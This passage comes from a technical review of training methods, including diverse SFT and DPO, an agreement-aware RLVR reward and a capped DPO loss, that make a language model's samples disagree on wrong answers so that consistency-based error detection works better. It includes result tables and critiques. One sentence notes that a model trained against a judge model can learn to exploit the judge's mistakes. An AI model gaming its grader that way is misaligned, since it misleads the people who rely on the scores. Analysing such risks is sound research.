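New sampling methods and base-model checks leave the chat model unchanged, but developers can also train the model so that its samples disagree when it is wrong. To improve detection, the training must reduce unanimity more for wrong answers than for right ones. A unanimity detector's AUROC is (1 + c − w)/2, where c and w are the shares of right and wrong answers that are unanimous. If c stays at 0.8, cutting w from 0.7 to 0.4 raises the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.70. If c also falls by 0.3, the AUROC stays at 0.55.

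A model needs some internal sign that it may be wrong in order to vary only its wrong answers on new questions. Such a sign seems to exist for many errors, since the probes in Tan and colleagues' study detected self-consistent errors much better than chance. But if a model has learned a misconception as firmly as a fact, there may be no such sign for training to use.

### Varied wordings of correct answers

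In a pilot on SQuAD, Li and colleagues found that about 12% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers were identical in all ten samples. Unanimous errors at that rate would still allow an AUROC of at least 0.88, but semantic entropy scored only 0.705 for this model and data set. Identical wording is stricter than identical meaning, so the share of wrong answers that have the same meaning in all ten samples (w) is probably higher than 12%. Wrong answers that recur in most samples and right answers that vary probably lower the score too.

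The researchers tried two kinds of training, neither of which uses wrong answers. For the SFT version, a language model rewrites the reference answer to each question up to nine times, given its earlier versions so that it can avoid repeating them. A judge model then checks the set, and the researchers discard the whole set if any answer differs in meaning. They train the chat model on every remaining wording. Because SFT moves a model towards the distribution of its training examples, this should make many wordings of the same answer probable.

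The DPO version uses pairs of lists. The preferred list contains several different wordings of the correct answer, and the rejected list contains near-copies of one wording. Both lists are correct, so the model learns only to prefer variety.

To test the detector, Li and colleagues graded one answer drawn at temperature 0.05 and computed semantic entropy from nine samples at 0.8. NQ-Open is a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages. The table gives the AUROCs, with ordinary SFT as a control.

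| Model and data set | Original | Ordinary SFT | Diverse SFT | Diverse DPO | Diverse SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B, SQuAD | 0.708 | 0.749 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.755 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.749 |
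| Llama 3 8B, NQ-Open | 0.676 | 0.745 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SQuAD | 0.692 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.739 |

Ordinary SFT, the control, produced much of the largest AUROC gain, which was from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen on TriviaQA. It reached 0.803 alone, and diverse SFT added only 0.002 to that. Across all nine combinations, the average AUROC was 0.712 for the original models, 0.736 after ordinary SFT, 0.749 after diverse SFT and 0.761 after both kinds of diverse training. Ordinary SFT therefore accounts for about half of the average gain.

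Some of the gain may also come from new errors. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA from 58.8% to 48.0%, and the combined method lowered it to 52.8%. The new errors are likely to be on questions where the model's answers were already uncertain, and such errors are easy to detect. They raise the AUROC even if the detector is no better at catching the old errors.

Diverse DPO gives cleaner evidence because it never lowered any model's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. On TriviaQA, it raised Qwen's AUROC to 0.807 while leaving accuracy at 58.8%. Its average AUROC was 0.746, which is 0.034 higher than the original models' average.

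Individual cells of the table are noisy. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/400 before rounding, which suggests that each test used 400 questions. If so, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025. The results at other temperatures also vary a lot. At a temperature of 1.0, the best tuned version of Qwen gained only 0.002 on TriviaQA but 0.164 on SQuAD. At 1.2, with 12 samples, it gained 0.081 on TriviaQA and 0.011 on SQuAD.

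### From wording to meaning

It is unclear why training a model to reword correct answers would change the meaning of its wrong ones. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question was what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, and the correct answer was white. Before training, the model answered orange in all nine samples. Afterwards, its answers included silver and blue, deep blue, black and gold, and crimson and gold. When asked which substance yields oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis, the model answered "Water" nine times before training and gave nine phrases afterwards, all of which still mentioned water.

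One possible explanation is that the original model always started its answer the same way, which hid its uncertainty. Training made other openings more likely. After an unusual opening, a model that has learned the fact can still state it, while a model that hasn't may give a different answer than usual.

The model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious word, which would be less welcome. "Crimson" looks like a strained attempt to reword "orange", and none of the nine new samples repeats the original colour. This habit would also damage correct answers that have no good synonym. That may have happened in the electrolysis example, where the low-temperature answer changed from "Water" to "Water electrolyte pair".

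To show that errors scatter more than right answers, Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 80% of right answers. On NQ-Open, 33.7% of errors fell below the threshold without diverse SFT and 19.0% with it. On SQuAD, the share dropped less, by about eight points to 22.4%. The NQ-Open figure appears inconsistent with the AUROCs. A detector that catches 81% of errors while flagging 20% of right answers would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.80, but the highest on NQ-Open is 0.752. A better test would compare results before and after training only on questions whose low-temperature answer stayed the same, which would remove the effect of new errors.

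Questions with several acceptable answers limit what this training can do. When asked for one reason that South Carolina gave for seceding, Llama named the preservation of slavery, but some samples named states' rights, so the entropy was high even though Llama's answer was correct. Encouraging more variety makes such false alarms more likely.

### Rewarding agreement only when the answer is right

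A more direct approach is to score the samples for the pattern that a detector needs. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, added such a score to RLVR. The model answers each training question eight times, and a judge model decides which answers are correct and which pairs agree in meaning. The reward for answer j is

R_j = Q_j + λ · [Q_j a_j + (1 − Q_j)(1 − a_j)]

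Q_j is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and a_j is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it. A correct answer scores higher when more of the others agree with it, and a wrong answer scores higher when fewer do. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the average for their group of eight more likely and the rest less likely.

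Suppose that five of eight samples name Toronto as the capital of Canada, two name Ottawa and one names Montreal:

| Answer | Agreement with the others | Reward, RLVR alone | Reward, λ = 0.8 | Reward, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 4/7 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Ottawa | 1/7 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Montreal | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Group average | | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

RLVR alone gives the wrong answers Toronto and Montreal the same reward. The new reward puts Toronto, the majority answer, below the average and Montreal above it, so training makes the wrong majority smaller. But at the final weight of 1.2, Montreal earns slightly more than Ottawa, so late in training the method can favour a rare wrong answer over a rare right one.

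The agreement score can't replace the reward for correctness. If one of eight answers is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways, the score is 0 for the right answer and 1 for each wrong one. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on this score alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training questions.

The method also gets no direct training signal from unanimous wrong answers, which are the errors that matter most. If all eight samples name Toronto, each gets a reward of 0, so none is above or below the average. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 appears in all eight samples 92% of the time. Sampling also used a nucleus cutoff of 0.95, so when a single token decides the answer and has a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler never draws an alternative. Any improvement on such a question has to come from training on questions where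 the samples disagreed.

Three chat models were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO, which contains questions typed into a search engine. The averages cover all four data sets.

| Model | Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.8% | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.173 |
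| Llama 3.1 8B | RLVR | 30.8% | 0.809 | 0.767 | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With agreement score | 27.0% | 0.913 | 0.834 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.6% | 0.841 | 0.788 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RLVR | 25.5% | 0.837 | 0.782 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With agreement score | 24.4% | 0.926 | 0.868 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 24.6% | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | RLVR | 30.7% | 0.794 | 0.748 | 0.206 |
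| Mistral 7B | With agreement score | 29.8% | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.130 |

Average AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.09 over the original models, and RLVR alone produced little or none of that gain. The improvement carried over to questions unlike those in training, with AUROC rising by 0.055 to 0.081 on TriviaQA. Llama reached an AUROC of 0.913 on HotpotQA, which by the ceiling formula means that at most 17% of the questions it got wrong there had unanimous samples.

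These AUROCs aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the two teams define a right answer differently. Yu and colleagues counted a question as right if at least half of 16 samples were correct. If seven samples correctly name Ottawa and the other nine give nine different wrong answers, the question counts as wrong, although the most common answer is right. This rule makes disagreement a sign of error partly by definition. They applied it to all three versions of each model, so it doesn't by itself explain the gains.

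The same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged answers in both training and testing, and a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring agreement by shared words instead of using a judge, though GPT-4.1 nano still decided which answers were correct. With this measure, average AUROC still rose from 0.717 to 0.799 for Llama and from 0.756 to 0.843 for Qwen, but only from 0.666 to 0.692 for Mistral.

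### A cap on the preference margin

DPO keeps widening the margin between a preferred and a rejected answer for as long as training continues. Huang and colleagues changed the loss so that it stops falling once the margin reaches a cap:

L = −log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = M₀ · exp(−γH/log V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's first-token distribution, and V is the vocabulary size. In the main experiment, M₀ is 3.8 and γ is 1. Once βΔ exceeds M, the pair no longer affects the model. The cap is lower for prompts on which the reference model is less certain, which is meant to keep the model from becoming more confident than its knowledge supports.

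The entropy term changes the cap only a little. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, M is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one candidate for the first token and 3.33 when it divides the probability evenly among four. In a test on 2,000 questions, a fixed cap left 142 confident errors and the default entropy-dependent cap left 138.

The cap is also loose for short answers. With β = 0.1, a limit of 3.33 on βΔ allows the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. For long responses, the same limit allows only a small change per token, because the log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

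After eight passes through the preference data, the model trained with the capped loss made 1,559 confident errors on 22,267 questions, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO. This is the 35.3% reduction that the abstract reports. But the Mistral model made 1,615 such errors before the experiment, so training with the capped loss lowered the count by only 56. The paper calls this starting model the base model, although another of its tables identifies it as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already made far more confident errors than the real base model.

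The cap therefore prevented most of the further damage from prolonged training without undoing the earlier tuning. Stopping standard DPO after one pass, which added only 15 confident errors, would have had a similar effect. With one pass of each method, the cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4%. It had a clearer benefit for accuracy, which stayed at 47.6% through ten passes but fell to 42.9% with standard DPO.

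Huang and colleagues also tested how well agreement among five samples detects wrong answers. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, its AUROC was 0.535 for the starting model, 0.508 after standard DPO and 0.658 with the cap. The higher score with the cap is surprising because the capped model made almost as many confident errors as the starting model and had a slightly larger gap between its top two tokens. Huang and colleagues don't say how many training passes these models had. The result needs repeating on ordinary questions, without selecting for high confidence.

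### Preserving variety in general

Other researchers have changed preference tuning to make creative writing or opinions more varied. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss but changed how they choose preference pairs. Their method, DivPO, samples many responses and scores them with a reward model. It uses the most unusual high-scoring response as the preferred one and the most common low-scoring response as the rejected one. Compared with standard DPO, this made invented characters up to 45.6% more varied at similar quality.

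On factual questions, DivPO's effect would depend on the reward. If the reward model gave all four Canadian cities similar scores, DivPO could pick Vancouver as the preferred answer because it is rare. With a reward for correctness, DivPO would reject the most common wrong answer, Toronto, and suppressing that answer would help a detector most. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on characters and stories, so applying it to factual questions is an extrapolation.

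Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the objective instead. The KL penalty in RLHF does two jobs, rewarding varied output and keeping the output probable under the reference model. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each job its own weight:

J(π) = E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when those answers have low probability under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF sets α equal to β. With a larger α, the optimum is the ordinary RLHF optimum raised to the power β/α, which is the same as sampling whole answers from the ordinary optimum at a temperature of α/β. In the Canadian example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the probability of Toronto from 0.93 to 0.68.

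Soft preference learning applies its temperature to whole answers, so it avoids much of the damage that a high token temperature does. In one example, a DPO model sampled at a token temperature of 1.4 began a story about a doctor and drifted into fragments of code, while soft preference learning produced readable stories at a whole-answer temperature of 2. For error detection, though, it has the same weakness as any temperature increase, because it reduces agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Slocum and colleagues report better calibration on multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't by itself show that the method is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

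### What the training costs

The methods aimed at detection need questions with known answers. Li and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions for SFT. Yu and colleagues used 10,000 and also needed a judge. For each group of eight answers, the judge checks every answer for correctness and each of the 28 pairs for agreement, which comes to 360,000 judgements for the whole training set. Replacing the judgements of agreement with a measure of word overlap lowered the average AUROC by 0.023 to 0.062. The capped DPO loss needs only preference pairs, but its benefit for detection is the least certain. All of these methods require access to the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use them.

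Adding the agreement score lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.8 percentage points compared with RLVR alone. This is a loss if the system must answer every question, but if it can decline, the better ranking makes up for it. Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over all possible shares of questions answered and over the four data sets, rose from 62.2% with RLVR to 63.6% with the agreement score. The gains for Qwen and Mistral were larger, at 4.8 and 4.0 points.

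Users may also want the same answer each time they ask. Yu and colleagues' reward partly meets this need, because it makes correct answers more consistent and only wrong ones more varied. A developer can hide the variation by showing one low-temperature answer and drawing the other samples in the background. This doesn't help if training has made the low-temperature answer itself worse, as with "Water electrolyte pair".

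A developer could instead let the original chat model answer users and run a separately tuned copy only as a detector. Li and colleagues tested this by using the tuned model's semantic entropy to predict errors in the original model's answers. For Qwen, this gave a higher AUROC than the original model's own entropy on all three data sets, by 0.01 to 0.05. It did worse on all three for Llama and on two for Mistral. Averaged over the nine pairs of model and data set, AUROC was 0.692 with the tuned model's entropy and 0.712 with the original model's.
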